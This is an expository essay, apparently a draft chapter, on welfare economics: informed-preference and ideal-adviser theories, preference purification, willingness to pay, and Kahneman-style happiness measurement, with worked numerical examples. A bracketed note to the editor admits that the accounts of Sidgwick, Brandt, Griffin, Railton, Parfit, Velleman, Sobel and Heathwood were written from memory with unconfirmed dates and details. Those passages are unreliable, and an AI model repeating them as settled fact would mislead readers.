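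Limits on screen time would help a person who scrolls past midnight against her own plans, even if all her friends stayed online. They wouldn't help the student in the table, who has no trouble leaving but would lose 5 units by leaving alone. She needs her friends to leave with her, and once they had, she wouldn't want to go back. The same person can have both problems. She may be on Instagram because her friends are, and still spend more time there than she needs to keep up with them.

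The student's willingness to pay correctly measures what the app is worth to her while her friends are on it, just as a worker's willingness to work for a raise correctly measured the value of getting ahead of other people. The mistake is to add up students' willingness to pay and treat the total as what the app is worth to everyone. Bursztyn and colleagues suggested that luxury brands could work similarly, since people who don't own them may seem to have low status.

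Their results come from college students, whose social lives may depend on these platforms more than other people's do. The method corrects only for the effects of other people's use and still relies on what students would pay. If students misjudge how they would feel in a world without Instagram, the corrected figure will also be wrong. The deactivation experiments can't show whether they do, because participants left Facebook or Instagram while most of their friends stayed.

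## Would better-informed preferences solve the problem?

When preferences rest on misjudgements, a natural solution is to count what people would want if they knew more, instead of what they want now. Philosophers have been refining this idea for over a century. It works well for many false beliefs, but it is less clear that it can correct a drive that persists when a person knows all the facts.

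### From better information to an ideal adviser

In the nineteenth century, Henry Sidgwick suggested that what is good for a person on the whole is what he would want now if he foresaw and fully imagined all the consequences of each course open to him. Imagining the consequences matters because people can know a fact without being affected by it. For example, a smoker who can recite the death rates may never have pictured herself struggling for breath.

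In 1979, the American philosopher Richard Brandt turned this into a test for particular desires. He proposed that a desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly calls the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. A man who avoids dogs because one bit him as a child might lose his aversion if he often reminded himself how few dogs bite. Brandt wanted the test to use only facts and logic, so that nobody's view of what is worth wanting could influence the result.

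Harsanyi's version required the right frame of mind as well as the right information. He also wanted to exclude malice, envy and other antisocial preferences. Fumagalli notes that some philosophers resist this exclusion because what is good for a person is a different question from what is morally good. An envious man may be better off when his rival fails, even if a government should ignore that benefit.

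In 1986, James Griffin argued that the strength of an informed desire should mean its rank among a person's priorities rather than how intense it feels. A craving can feel overwhelming and still rank below almost everything else the person cares about. This definition would help with Marshall's problem if economists could observe the ranking, but what people pay in a shop may reflect the craving instead.

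In Peter Railton's version, also from 1986, what is good for someone is what they would want their actual self to want if they were fully informed and rational. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels miserable in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would be hard to digest. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, so on this account clear fluids are good for him.

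Philosophers call Railton's view an ideal-adviser theory. A full-information theory instead bases a person's welfare on what she would want for herself if she were informed, so it implies that the woman should get the rare bottle of wine even though she couldn't appreciate it.

### Which mistakes would an adviser correct?

An ideal adviser would correct Lonnie's mistake and the thirsty woman's wish to drink from the glass of arsenic, as well as some failures that information alone wouldn't fix. Ng's Mr. C already knows that staying in the hotel room will lower his expected happiness. But his adviser isn't in the room, and if the adviser shares Mr. C's aim of maximising Mr. C's happiness, the adviser will want him to leave. Similarly, an adviser who hasn't just seen someone light up can recommend against a cigarette without craving one.

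Ng's objection is harder to meet when the drive also affects the adviser's judgement. Suppose another man in the hotel room, with the same information as Mr. C, calmly judges that the night is worth the risk. He gives sex more weight than its contribution to his happiness warrants, and he would advise his actual self to stay. Railton's theory then implies that staying is good for him. A theorist could require the adviser to be free of such drives, but would then face Harsanyi's difficulty over neglect of the future, because the obvious reason for the requirement is that it makes people happier. Fumagalli cites the philosopher Alexander Sarch's similar point that the theory explains little if being fully informed includes knowing the true theory of welfare.

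Someone who rejects Ng's premise that welfare is happiness can say that the calm man values sex for more than the happiness it brings, and full information doesn't settle that dispute.

Fanciullo points out in *On Sense and Preference* that even a perfectly rational person might prefer to suffer some harm in another person's place. Satisfying that preference need not make her better off. An economist who somehow knew everyone's ideal preferences would still have to subtract their concern for others to measure welfare, as in Ng's two-person society.

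### The harmless drug

Derek Parfit devised a case in which a person has no false beliefs and always gets what she wants. Someone offers to make her life better by injecting her with an addictive drug. From then on, she will wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful at first, but it becomes very painful if it goes unmet for an hour. She will have a free, unlimited supply, so she can satisfy it at once. The injections feel neither good nor bad, and they don't harm her or change the rest of her day.

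Over fifty years she will satisfy her morning desire for the drug 365 × 50 = 18,250 times. On the simplest preference theory, her welfare is the total strength of her satisfied desires minus the total strength of her unsatisfied ones. If each morning's desire has a strength of 10, the drug adds 182,500 to the total. If her wish to raise a family has a strength of 10,000, then on this theory the drug does more than eighteen times as much for her as having the family. Most people would think the drug does nothing for her.

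Correcting the addict's beliefs won't help, because she is right that she needs the injection and knows what will happen without it. Parfit's solution was to replace theories that add up separate desires, which he called "summative", with "global" theories, which count only preferences about one's whole life or about a part of it considered as a whole. If asked to compare her life with and without the addiction, she would probably prefer to live without it, or not care, and in either case her 18,250 satisfied desires would add nothing to her welfare under a global theory.

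He made a similar point about the length of a life. Someone might prefer fifty excellent years to an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living. If each year of the long life contains slightly more satisfaction than frustration, a summative theory implies that the long life is better once it is long enough, whereas a global theory can be consistent with the person's own ranking.

Global preferences have problems too. Many people have never compared whole lives, and their answers may depend on which features of each life they happen to think about. The addiction might also change the woman's global preference. If she came to be glad of the drug after ten years, we would need to decide whether to count her preference before the first injection or her later one.

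An economist measuring her welfare in dollars would face the same choice. Suppose that, once addicted, she would pay $20 each morning to avoid the pain of missing an injection. The drug is free, so Marshall's method gives her a consumer surplus of $365,000 over fifty years. Before the first injection, she might have been unwilling to pay anything for a lifetime supply of the drug. Both answers are accurate and well informed, but they value different things. The $20 is the value of a dose to someone who already needs one, so adding up the daily amounts ignores the fact that the drug created the need. Her earlier answer values the whole arrangement, including the addiction.

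### Can the desires people actually have be enough?

Chris Heathwood defended the actual-desire theory of welfare against the objection that some desires are too ill-informed or irrational to matter. In *The Problem of Defective Desires* (2005), he argued that satisfying a defective desire can be good in itself and still make a person worse off overall, because it frustrates her other desires. Suppose the thirsty woman wants to drink what is in her glass with a strength of 5, and her plans for the rest of her life have a combined strength of 1,000. If she drinks the arsenic, she satisfies the weaker desire but frustrates all those plans. The theory therefore correctly implies that drinking it is bad for her overall, without appealing to what she would want if she knew more.

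This reply works well for many cases, including Ng's woman who wanted to look at a terrible photograph. But it helps philosophers more than economists. In the drink example, the woman's willingness to pay still reflects only her desire for the drink. To work out the loss, an economist would have to know about all her other desires and how the drink would affect them. Actual desires can also be too narrow. A boy who has never heard a violin may have no desire that playing one would satisfy, though he might love it.

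Heathwood has a further reply to Parfit's drug example, based on a distinction that Fanciullo also uses. Heathwood says we have a genuine desire for something when it attracts or excites us, and a behavioural desire when we are only disposed to get it, as when someone who loathes the dentist makes an appointment. If the addict is moved to inject but finds nothing appealing about it, only her behavioural desire is satisfied, and a theory that counts only genuine desires can ignore it. The cocaine users who kept pressing a button they called worthless may have been in a similar position.

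Saying what makes a desire genuine is difficult. Fanciullo lists several typical features of a preference and the desires behind it: we are motivated to get what we want, we tend to feel pleasure when we get it or imagine getting it, our attention goes to things we associate with it, and seeing or smelling it strengthens all these effects. Berridge and Robinson's experiments suggest that strong motivation and attention can continue without much pleasure. If motivation and attention without pleasure are enough for a genuine desire, the cravings of many addicts count after all. If pleasure is necessary, the theory gets much closer to hedonism.

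### Could a fully informed self speak for the person?

Several philosophers doubt that the adviser's preferences would be a good guide even if we could find out what they were. David Velleman objected in 1988 that Brandt's test has no single result, because the same facts can be presented vividly in many ways, and each may affect a person differently. A woman deciding whether to have a knee operation could watch a film of the surgery or look at photographs of former patients hiking. Both are accurate, but the film might put her off and the photographs might persuade her. Looking at both wouldn't settle which should influence her more.

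David Sobel objected in 1994 that, to compare two lives properly, the adviser seems to need to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives are what they are partly because the people living them haven't known anything else. Sobel's example is an Amish life. A person who has also experienced cities, universities and a dozen careers can't know what that life is like for someone who has never considered leaving. She could try each life in turn, forgetting the others, and recover all her memories at the end. But she would still be reacting to all the remembered lives as one person, and her reactions might depend on which life came last.

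Sobel also thought that a fully informed adviser might see an ordinary life much as we see life after severe brain damage. She might even think her actual self would be better off dead, given how little that self can understand or enjoy. Railton's theory doesn't rule this out, because the adviser could want something for her actual self's sake and still judge that self's life unfairly.

Fumagalli quotes two worries from 1995 about how different the adviser would be. Connie Rosati worried that the actual person might not recognise the adviser's judgements as authoritative, and Don Loeb that the adviser might be so different that even her wishes for the actual person would be irrelevant. For example, a shy man who became fearless as he learned more might want his shy self to give speeches. The shy man could reasonably ask why that preference should decide what is good for him.

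These objections are strongest when the adviser has unlimited information. Lonnie's adviser needs to know about dehydration and milk, and learning about them wouldn't turn Lonnie into somebody else. Choosing a career or a religion is much harder, because the relevant information seems to include what it would be like to become a different sort of person. So people may be least able to rely on an ideal adviser in the decisions that matter most to them.

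### Is there a consistent preference to recover?

Economists who want to correct people's choices usually try to work out what someone would have bought, eaten or saved if she had reasoned properly, rather than asking about her life as a whole. Daniel Hausman called this "preference purification". Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who popularised "nudges", define bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

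Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argued that there may be no consistent preference underneath people's mistakes. They cited a 1990 experiment in which some students chose between receiving a coffee mug and receiving various amounts of money, while others already had a mug and said whether they would sell it for the same amounts. Everyone would leave with either a mug or money, but the median value of the mug was $3.12 for the choosers and $7.12 for the sellers. Being told that one already owns the mug doesn't seem like a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, but that doesn't tell us whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

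The economist's choice between the two figures matters. If a mug costs $5, buying one makes a typical student $1.88 worse off by the first figure and $2.12 better off by the second.

Infante and colleagues also imagined Joe, a cafeteria customer who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. SuperReasoner is their version of Joe with unlimited information, intelligence, attention and self-control. He knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how much he will enjoy the cake. But he has the same feelings as Joe, and the facts may not determine how much enjoyment is worth how much health. If they don't, he makes no error of reasoning by taking whichever is at the front. Even if rationality required him to always choose the same one, his choice would be arbitrary, and we couldn't infer from it what Joe really prefers.

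Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden concluded that preference purification treats a person as an inner rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. Psychologists have found many mechanisms that affect our choices, but they have no theory of an inner agent who would choose consistently without those mechanisms. Kahneman's slow, reflective thinking doesn't serve as this agent, since it may have evolved to help with particular difficulties and not to make every decision by itself.

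Some choices are clearly mistakes. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who pays more for exactly the same electricity has probably made one, because we can rank the tariffs by price without asking how she feels. We have no such external ranking for cake and fruit.

Hausman replied that economists can purify preferences without believing in an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck, 2022) describes Hausman's example of a woman who cares about her health but goes on sugar binges and regrets them straight afterwards. From her other attitudes, we can infer that she would prefer fruit to cake if she were rational. Beck develops the reply by distinguishing procedural rationality, which depends on how a person arrived at her attitudes, from structural rationality, which depends only on whether those attitudes fit together. On Beck's account, purified preferences are those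 the woman would have if her attitudes were structurally rational, so nothing inside her has to produce them.

This answers the charge of bad psychology, but there can be more than one way to make a person's preferences consistent. A student could make her valuations of the mug consistent by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or anything in between. The woman who regrets her binges is an easier case because her regret and her concern for her health both count against bingeing, whereas Joe may not regret choosing either the cake or the fruit.

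### Valuing opportunity instead

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner agent, has proposed that economists stop ranking options by how good they are for people. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), he defended an opportunity criterion. As Thoma (2021) explains it in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, a person's welfare increases whenever she keeps all her existing options and gains another, even if her preferences are inconsistent or she never uses the new option. Sugden addresses his recommendations to citizens, who must each be able to see that a policy is in their interests, rather than to a planner who wants to improve their lives.

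The criterion doesn't require us to decide what Joe would want if he were rational, but it leaves many policies unranked. The beer drinker, for example, overlooks a cost of 4 per litre. If the government taxes beer at that rate and keeps the money, his opportunities shrink, so he is worse off by Sugden's criterion. If it also gives him a refund of 8, he has more money left than before the tax when he buys less than 2 litres, and less when he buys more. Neither set of opportunities contains the other, so the criterion doesn't rank them.

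Even when a measure of opportunity can rank two situations, its ranking can conflict with the evidence about happiness. Hsee's participants seemed to benefit when they could earn no more than 12 chocolates, although the limit only removed options. A person who values freedom for its own sake could still object to the limit. But that objection treats opportunity as a separate value, and an economist can't use it to measure how much the thirteenth chocolate was worth to the person who would have earned it.

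### Living with inconsistent choices

Thoma accepts much of the criticism of preference purification but thinks that one method, which Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed in 2007 and 2009, survives it. She begins with a dilemma for anyone who believes in hidden consistent preferences. If these are attitudes that people already have, psychology gives us little reason to believe in them. If they are only what people would prefer in better circumstances, they may have little to do with what people care about now.

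Her solution starts from desires about particular features of the options. A customer in the cafeteria may want food that is tasty, healthy and cheap, and form an overall preference only when she has to choose. These desires are the customer's ends, and her overall preference is a judgement about how to achieve them, so it can be mistaken by her own standards. The desires may also be too vague to determine a single ranking.

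In Bernheim and Rangel's method, the economist first discards choices that are clearly mistakes. Thoma's example is a vegetarian with a sweet tooth who avoids mince pies because she thinks they contain meat. In Bernheim's 2016 version, a choice counts as a mistake only if the person misunderstood the options, given the information she had, and would otherwise have chosen something else. The economist then uses the remaining choices to compare options. One option counts as better for someone than another if she never chooses the second when the first is available. If she sometimes chooses cake over fruit and sometimes fruit over cake, the method doesn't determine which is better for her.

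Suppose a person valued a mug at $3.12 in one setting and $7.12 in the other. The method implies that the mug is worth more than $3 and less than $8 to her. If it costs $4, buying it makes her between $0.88 worse off and $3.12 better off. Her choices don't support a more precise estimate, so we can't tell whether she should buy it. According to Thoma, the gap may exist because the person's desires are imprecise or because we lack the evidence to call either choice a mistake. In both cases, an economist who wants to respect the person's judgement should not narrow the range.

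The method handles inconsistency better than excessive wanting. A smoker who buys cigarettes only after seeing someone else smoke makes inconsistent choices, so the economist at least learns that something is uncertain. A heavier smoker may buy them every time, and if she understands exactly what she is buying, the 2016 version implies that cigarettes are better for her than the money she spends on them. Mr. C understands his options too. Infante and colleagues describe an earlier version that also excluded choices made when something impaired a person's ability to carry out her own plans. That version might exclude Mr. C's choice, but an economist would need evidence of the impairment beyond the choice itself.

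### How much information is enough?

Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences depends on requiring less idealisation than Brandt or Railton did. He rejects ideal preferences as untenable, so he avoids most of the objections about a superhuman adviser, since reading the label on a bottle doesn't turn someone into a different person.

He also denies that economists need an inner agent. Whether a preference is informed and consistent doesn't depend on any particular psychological process, and economists can check by asking factual questions to see whether people understand their options, tracking their eyes to see whether they looked at every option, or asking whether they would make the same choice again. People who learn that their choices are intransitive are often willing to revise them, which suggests that they accept consistency as a standard. When choices conflict, economists can sometimes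 still put upper and lower limits on what someone would pay, as with the mug. He concedes that this may not work when nearly all of someone's choices are inconsistent, but thinks such cases are rare.

This is a good reply to the claim that informed preferences are always impossible to find, but it is less convincing as an argument that satisfying them makes people better off. Fumagalli says that well-informed and consistent preferences tend to bring people higher "welfare-relevant payoffs" than ill-informed or inconsistent ones. That is plausible when someone has a goal and wrong beliefs about how to reach it. But theories of welfare can disagree about what counts as a payoff. A hedonist, for example, would count only happiness. Where the theories disagree, we can't show that the payoffs are higher without already knowing what counts as one.

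The medical students who ranked hospitals come close to meeting Fumagalli's standard, yet they gave up some expected happiness for prestige. Their rankings may be what welfare consists in on Fumagalli's view, but Ng would see them as showing that even good information can't make a preference a measure of happiness.

### Does thinking it over help?

Informed preferences are supposed to come from careful judgement as well as information, but some kinds of careful thought can make choices worse. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) showed 43 female students five posters. Two were paintings by Monet and Van Gogh, and three were humorous, such as a cat on a rope with the caption "Gimme a Break". Half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the others wrote about their studies and career plans. All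 of them rated the posters and were then unexpectedly offered one to take home, which they chose in private. About three weeks later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they still had the poster and had hung it up, and how much they liked it.

| | Wrote about their studies | Gave reasons about the posters |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of the art posters (1 to 9) | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Average rating of the humorous posters (1 to 9) | 3.9 | 5.5 |
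| Took home an art poster | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction (in standard scores, average 0) | 0.26 | −0.26 |

The students who gave reasons initially liked their chosen posters just as much as the other students liked theirs, so their disappointment came later. Wilson and colleagues think it is easier to explain what is good about a funny cat than about a Monet. Students who gave reasons temporarily adopted the opinions those reasons supported. Their usual taste returned once the poster was on the wall and they had stopped analysing it.

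The later disappointment broadly fits this explanation. Students who gave reasons and took a humorous poster were the least satisfied, though only six of them were reached by phone. But those who gave reasons and still chose an art poster also seem to have been less satisfied than the control group, and a temporary change of taste doesn't obviously explain why. Perhaps the analysis led some of them to choose the wrong painting, or perhaps it affected how they saw it in some other way.

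It is unclear whether the result would hold up in a direct replication with a larger sample. The same laboratory had found related effects before. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams, and those who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts than those who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose college courses, and analysing reasons again moved their choices away from expert opinion. But a student can enjoy a jam that experts dislike. The poster experiment is better evidence about welfare because it measured the students' own later satisfaction, though only once and for a small purchase.

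These results count more against asking people for reasons, which is one way to find informed preferences, than against the idea of informed preferences itself. In the poster experiment, giving reasons mainly changed the ratings of students who had taken few art courses. Their later satisfaction also fell the most, although the difference between them and students who knew more about art could have been due to chance. Knowledge may therefore protect people from being misled by their own reasons. The students spent only a short time on their answers, so the experiment can't show what months of thought would do. But an economist who asks people to justify their preferences before she records them may learn which features are easiest to describe, which may not be the ones they will enjoy.

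[Note to the editor, to be deleted: the supplied pages don't cover Sidgwick, Brandt, Griffin, Railton's Lonnie, Parfit's addiction case, Velleman, Sobel's Amish and brain-damage examples, or Heathwood's 2005 paper beyond a footnote. I describe these from memory, so their dates and details still need confirming. The search for replications of the poster experiment was also cut short and needs finishing.]

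## Should happiness be measured instead?

An economist who can't work out what people would prefer on reflection could ask how they feel instead. Ng thinks happiness is the right thing to measure in principle, because he considers it the only thing that is good in itself. Kahneman and his colleagues proposed a way to measure it. Their critics argue that happiness leaves out too much of what makes a life go well, and some doubt that there are amounts of happiness to measure.

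### Preferences without feelings

Ng thinks people want money, status and job security only because they expect these things to make them happier or less unhappy, while they want happiness for its own sake. He argues that we know enjoyment is good and suffering is bad just by feeling them, and that we don't perceive the value of anything else so directly. He therefore thinks that anyone who claims something else is valuable for its own sake, whether alongside happiness or instead of it, has the burden of showing why.

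To compare happiness with preferences, Ng imagined an advanced computer that has preferences but no feelings. He thought its preferences clearly shouldn't count morally. Someone might reply that only human preferences count, so he added a later computer that does feel pain and joy. He thought most people would agree that its welfare matters, as they would for an animal. If so, the first computer's preferences don't count because it lacks feelings, not because it isn't human.

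The example is a problem for anyone who thinks satisfying a preference is always good. It doesn't show that happiness is the only good, because a creature might need feelings to have any welfare and still benefit from things other than happiness. Freud had feelings, and he wanted to think clearly even though it hurt. A preference theorist could also deny that the first computer wants anything in the relevant sense, since nothing appeals to it.

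Ng admitted that happiness is hard to measure in practice, but he was optimistic about finding new sources of it. In *A Case for Happiness, Cardinalism, and Interpersonal Comparability*, he called for research on stimulating the brain's pleasure centres, which James Olds and Peter Milner had discovered in the 1950s. Their rats pressed a lever repeatedly to get the stimulation. By Berridge and Robinson's reasoning, the lever-pressing shows that the rats wanted the stimulation, but not that they enjoyed it, so anyone who wants to measure happiness instead of preferences needs evidence of how things feel.

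### Adding up moments

Kahneman calculates total utility by giving each feeling a value and multiplying it by how long the feeling lasts. Suppose a woman is choosing between a house far from her job and a flat close to it. The invented figures below cover the 16 hours she is awake on a working day, where 0 is a neutral feeling.

| | House: hours × feeling | Flat: hours × feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Commuting | 2 × −1 = −2 | 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 |
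| Working | 8 × 1 = 8 | 8 × 1 = 8 |
| Seeing friends | 0 | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 |
| Being at home | 6 × 1.5 = 9 | 6 × 1.25 = 7.5 |
| Total | 15 | 19.5 |

Her day is happier in the flat, even if she would pay more for the house. Loewenstein and Ubel (2008), in *Hedonic adaptation and the role of decision and experience utility*, describe this independence from choice as the main attraction of Kahneman's proposal. A measure of experience can show that people chose badly, which is impossible with a measure that assumes they choose what is best for them. It can also compare an addict's life with a non-addict's when the two have different preferences.

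Researchers can collect the ratings by having a device beep at intervals and asking people how they feel each time. It is cheaper to ask people to go back over a day and rate each episode. Kahneman and his collaborators did this with working women in Texas, who rated each episode from 0 to 6 on several feelings. Eating averaged 4.34 for positive feelings, exercise 4.31 and watching television 4.19. Asking about short episodes should reduce duration neglect, because the researcher multiplies each rating by the episode's length instead of relying on people to account for duration from memory.

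The sum requires more than a ranking of moments. In the example, an hour at 3 has to be worth three hours at 1. In Kahneman's theory, this information comes from an observer who ranks whole stretches of experience. Adler (2013), in *Happiness Surveys and Public Policy*, objected that observers may disagree. Suppose the woman enjoys experience A more than B and B more than C. One observer thinks an hour of each is worth two hours of the next, while another thinks it is worth three. If an hour of C counts as 1, they value two options as follows:

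| | One hour of A | Two hours of B and one of C |
|---|---|---|
| First observer | 4 | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
| Second observer | 9 | 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 |

Both observers accept the woman's ranking of her own feelings and obey Kahneman's axioms, but they disagree about which option is better. No single set of values can represent both of their rankings.

In practice, Kahneman's team left out the observer and averaged the women's ratings, so we can't be sure that a 4 is worth twice as much as a 2. The team also used a simpler measure, the U-index, which is the share of time people spend in an unpleasant state. It avoids the problem by ignoring intensity, so an hour of mild irritation counts the same as an hour of agony.

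Adler found it unclear whether the observer is supposed to say which episode she would prefer to live through or which she judges better for the woman. If she is supposed to state her preference, a measure meant to replace preferences depends on someone's preferences for its scale.

### What is a happiness survey evidence of?

Hausman, who thought that economists do better with preferences, objected that the notion of happiness is ambiguous. For example, one American survey asks people whether they are "very happy, pretty happy, or not too happy" these days, while others ask how satisfied they are with their lives. A researcher who calls both answers "happiness" hasn't said which one a policy should increase.

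Adler pointed out that economists may treat a high rating either as evidence that a person has what she prefers or as evidence that she feels good. In his example, a scientist's colleagues let him believe he made a discovery that he never made. He would give the same rating if he had made it, but he doesn't have what he wanted.

This distinction affects what a price means when economists derive it from satisfaction surveys. Suppose that an extra $1,000 a year goes with a rise of 0.02 points in life satisfaction, and a quieter street with a rise of 0.1 points. The quiet then appears to be worth 0.1/0.02 × $1,000 = $5,000 a year. To treat this as the amount people would willingly pay, the economist has to assume that people have similar preferences and use the scale in the same way. Adler compared it to asking one woman to rate chocolate ice cream and another to rate vanilla. If both answer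 7, we still don't know which flavour either woman prefers. He thought it better to ask people directly what they would give up, at least when we want to know their preferences.

If the $5,000 is supposed to reflect how people feel, it doesn't matter whether they would pay it, but the economist then has to explain why feelings should be the measure of welfare. Adler, like Hausman, denied that welfare consists only of feelings. He described two men, Cheery and Grumpy, whose health, income and social lives are about the same. Cheery is in a good mood but forgets much of what happens to him and knows little. Grumpy's mood is neutral or slightly worse, but he notices the sights and sounds around him, remembers his past in detail, and has taught himself a great deal. Adler thought it far from clear that Cheery's life is better.

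A hedonist can insist that it is. The example is less of a problem for Kahneman, who proposed his sum as a measure of only one part of well-being. But then a government can't use his sum to decide whether to choose a policy that makes people happier and less healthy.

### People who are ill and happy

Some of the best evidence that happiness and preferences can differ comes from studies of seriously ill people. Loewenstein and Ubel describe a study in which dialysis patients and healthy people recorded their moods for a week whenever a handheld device beeped. The two groups' moods differed only slightly. Yet in earlier research, many dialysis patients said they would give up more than half of their remaining years to have normal kidneys.

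Loewenstein and Ubel also asked people with a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, to imagine they had ten years to live and say how much of that time they would give up to have normal bowels for the rest. The median answer was 18 months, although their moods were similar to those of people without a colostomy. If life feels equally good either way, someone who makes this trade loses 15 percent of her remaining happiness without being any happier in the years she has left.

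The patients may not be as happy as they seem, because people use answer scales differently. In one study, older people rating their health against "perfect health" seemed to think of perfect health for their age, since their ratings fell when the researchers specified perfect health for a 20-year-old. In another, people from different countries ranked descriptions of patients with limited mobility in much the same order but disagreed about whether to call a given difficulty "severe" or "extreme".

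Loewenstein and Ubel tested whether people who are ill give high ratings just because they have come to use high numbers more freely. They asked people with diabetes or emphysema, and people without, to rate life with these illnesses and with 26 other misfortunes, such as dandruff, an unpleasant boss and quadriplegia. If so, the patients would have rated the other misfortunes higher too. They didn't, and they also ranked their own illness as less bad compared with the others. In a telephone survey, people with Parkinson's disease reported the same life satisfaction whether or not they knew they were being called as patients, so they don't seem to have been pretending to be happier than they were.

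Many patients therefore probably do adapt, and a hedonist could conclude that they are wrong to want a cure so much. When people are asked about a colostomy, they focus on it and may exaggerate how much happier they would be without it. Loewenstein, Ubel and colleagues tested whether overlooking adaptation distorts such trade-offs by having people recall how their feelings about past events had faded. In an earlier study, this exercise had led people to give higher ratings to life with a disability. But it didn't significantly change how many years of life people would give up, or how large a risk of death they would accept, to avoid a disability. These people were imagining the conditions, so the result is only indirect evidence about actual patients.

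Loewenstein and Ubel's explanation is that people care about what they are able to do, even when they have stopped feeling bad about what they can't. People also care about how their lives end. In another study, participants could shorten a patient's healthy life in exchange for better care in the final month, such as less pain or more support for the family. The median participant gave up more than seven months of healthy life for a single improvement. On Kahneman's sum, this makes sense only if the improvement adds at least as much happiness to the final month as the lost months would have contained. However, the participants compared the two deaths side by side, which may have exaggerated the difference.

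In *Utility and Happiness*, Kimball and Willis (2023) proposed a theory that would explain why a patient who has adapted to an illness still wants a cure. They think happiness has two parts, a baseline mood and a temporary reaction to news about how well one's life will go. Suppose a diagnosis makes a man's future worse by 40 units, his mood drops by 4 points, and the drop halves each month. After five months, his future is still 40 units worse, but his mood is only about 0.1 points below normal because the news is old, so his mood is a poor measure of how bad his situation is.

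On this theory, baseline mood, like health, is one good among others, and people may knowingly give up some of it. But the theory defines how well a life goes by what the person would choose. It can therefore explain why the man would still pay a great deal for a cure, but it can't show that the cure would benefit him that much. If he craved cigarettes just as strongly, the theory would need some other basis for calling the craving a mistake.

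### Are there amounts of happiness?

Ng doubted that the man in Tianjin got enough pleasure from showing off his phone to make up for four months of hunger. Ng seems to be comparing the amount of pleasure with the amount of suffering, and finding that the man's desire didn't match the result. But what would make it true that the suffering was greater?

Parfit discussed someone who endures intense cold on a mountain for the sake of a sublime view. He suggested that a pleasure is greater than a pain when we have reason to choose both rather than neither. On this account, we can't first measure the pleasure of the view and the pain of the cold and then work out whether the climb is worthwhile, because calling the pleasure greater already means that it is worth the cold.

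James Griffin made a similar suggestion, quoted in Knutsson (2016). He thought that in some situations we can't separate judging that an amount of happiness equals an amount of unhappiness from being indifferent to having both. If the climber would accept this much cold for the view but no more, we may say that the two are equal, but we are only describing her preference. It then makes no sense to ask whether her preference matches the amounts of happiness and unhappiness.

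Thomas Hurka described an objector who says that calling a pain more intense than a pleasure only means that the pain is more bad than the pleasure is good. In her view, no independent psychological fact makes the comparison true. Knutsson largely agrees with her. He thinks that when people disagree about whether a population contains more happiness than suffering, they are often disagreeing about which lives are worth living.

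Griffin's suggestion that a person's own preferences set the scale is the more damaging one for Ng. If the man in Tianjin still thought on reflection that his phone was worth the hunger, there is no further fact about his happiness to show that he was wrong. If values set the scale instead, Ng can still say that the man cared too much about his phone, but this would be a value judgement rather than a measurement.

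Ng finds it incredible that anyone doubts we can compare differences in happiness. We can obviously tell that the difference between an ant bite and being thrown into a pool of sulphuric acid is bigger than the difference between our present situation and an ant bite. If we could only rank experiences, we could say that we prefer our present situation to the bite and the bite to the acid, but not which difference is bigger. Ng admits that it is often hard to judge how much happier one thing makes us than another, but it is also hard to judge which of two differently shaped containers holds more water, even though the water in each has a volume.

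The acid example shows that we can compare differences between pains, but not that pain and pleasure belong on one scale. We could settle the question about the water by pouring both containers into a measuring jug, so Ng needs an equivalent for happiness. He proposes counting barely noticeable steps up or down from a neutral feeling. But a person might refuse ten steps of pain in exchange for eleven of pleasure, and the count alone doesn't show that she is mistaken. Ng's proof that each step has equal value starts from an axiom about which gambles are better, so it too relies on a judgement about what to prefer.

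These doubts don't affect every comparison. A person can tell that one headache is worse than another, or that the second cup of coffee tastes better than the first, without deciding how much pain a pleasure is worth. We can also compare two experiences when one contains everything in the other plus some pain. The amnesic's faulty toaster gives him the same breakfast plus a shock, and the long cold-water trial repeats the short one and adds 30 painful seconds. In these cases, we can check what people want against how it feels and find that they want the worse experience.

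Comparisons across different kinds of experience are less reliable, and most important decisions involve them. The woman choosing a home has to weigh boredom on a train against evenings with friends. Even a hedonist who is sure the woman would be happier in the flat may be unable to say by how much. Estimating how far her willingness to pay exceeds the benefit is harder still, because it requires a ratio. Moments that are both pleasant and painful, such as nostalgic ones, raise the same problem within a single experience. Adler asked whether a series of evenly bittersweet moments is worth the same as a series of neutral ones.

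If preferences set the scale, people can still make mistakes about their happiness, but the mistakes are conflicts between preferences. A smoker may badly want a cigarette now, but prefer the day without it when she has no craving and remembers both kinds of day. To call the cigarette a mistake, we would have to trust her second preference more than her first. That is easier to defend than trusting Ng's estimate of her happiness, but it brings back the problem of deciding which preferences count.

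These doubts don't give us reason to trust willingness to pay. It has a clear unit, but it measures how much people want one thing relative to others. Knutsson notes that sceptics also doubt whether strengths of preference can be added across people, because no one makes choices as all of those people at once.

### Combining feelings and preferences

Economists can use information about feelings without assuming that happiness is all that matters. The simplest way is to tell people how others in a situation feel, then ask what they would give up to be in it or avoid it. For example, economists could tell a healthy person that dialysis patients' moods are close to normal before asking how many years of life she would give up to avoid needing dialysis.

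Adler proposed describing people's feelings as part of each option. For example, people might choose between an income of $60,000 with constant anxiety about pollution and an income of $57,000 without the anxiety. Their answers would show what relief from anxiety is worth to them, separately from any reduction in illness. He doesn't need to assume that everyone weighs feelings in the same way, or that pleasure and pain lie on a single scale.

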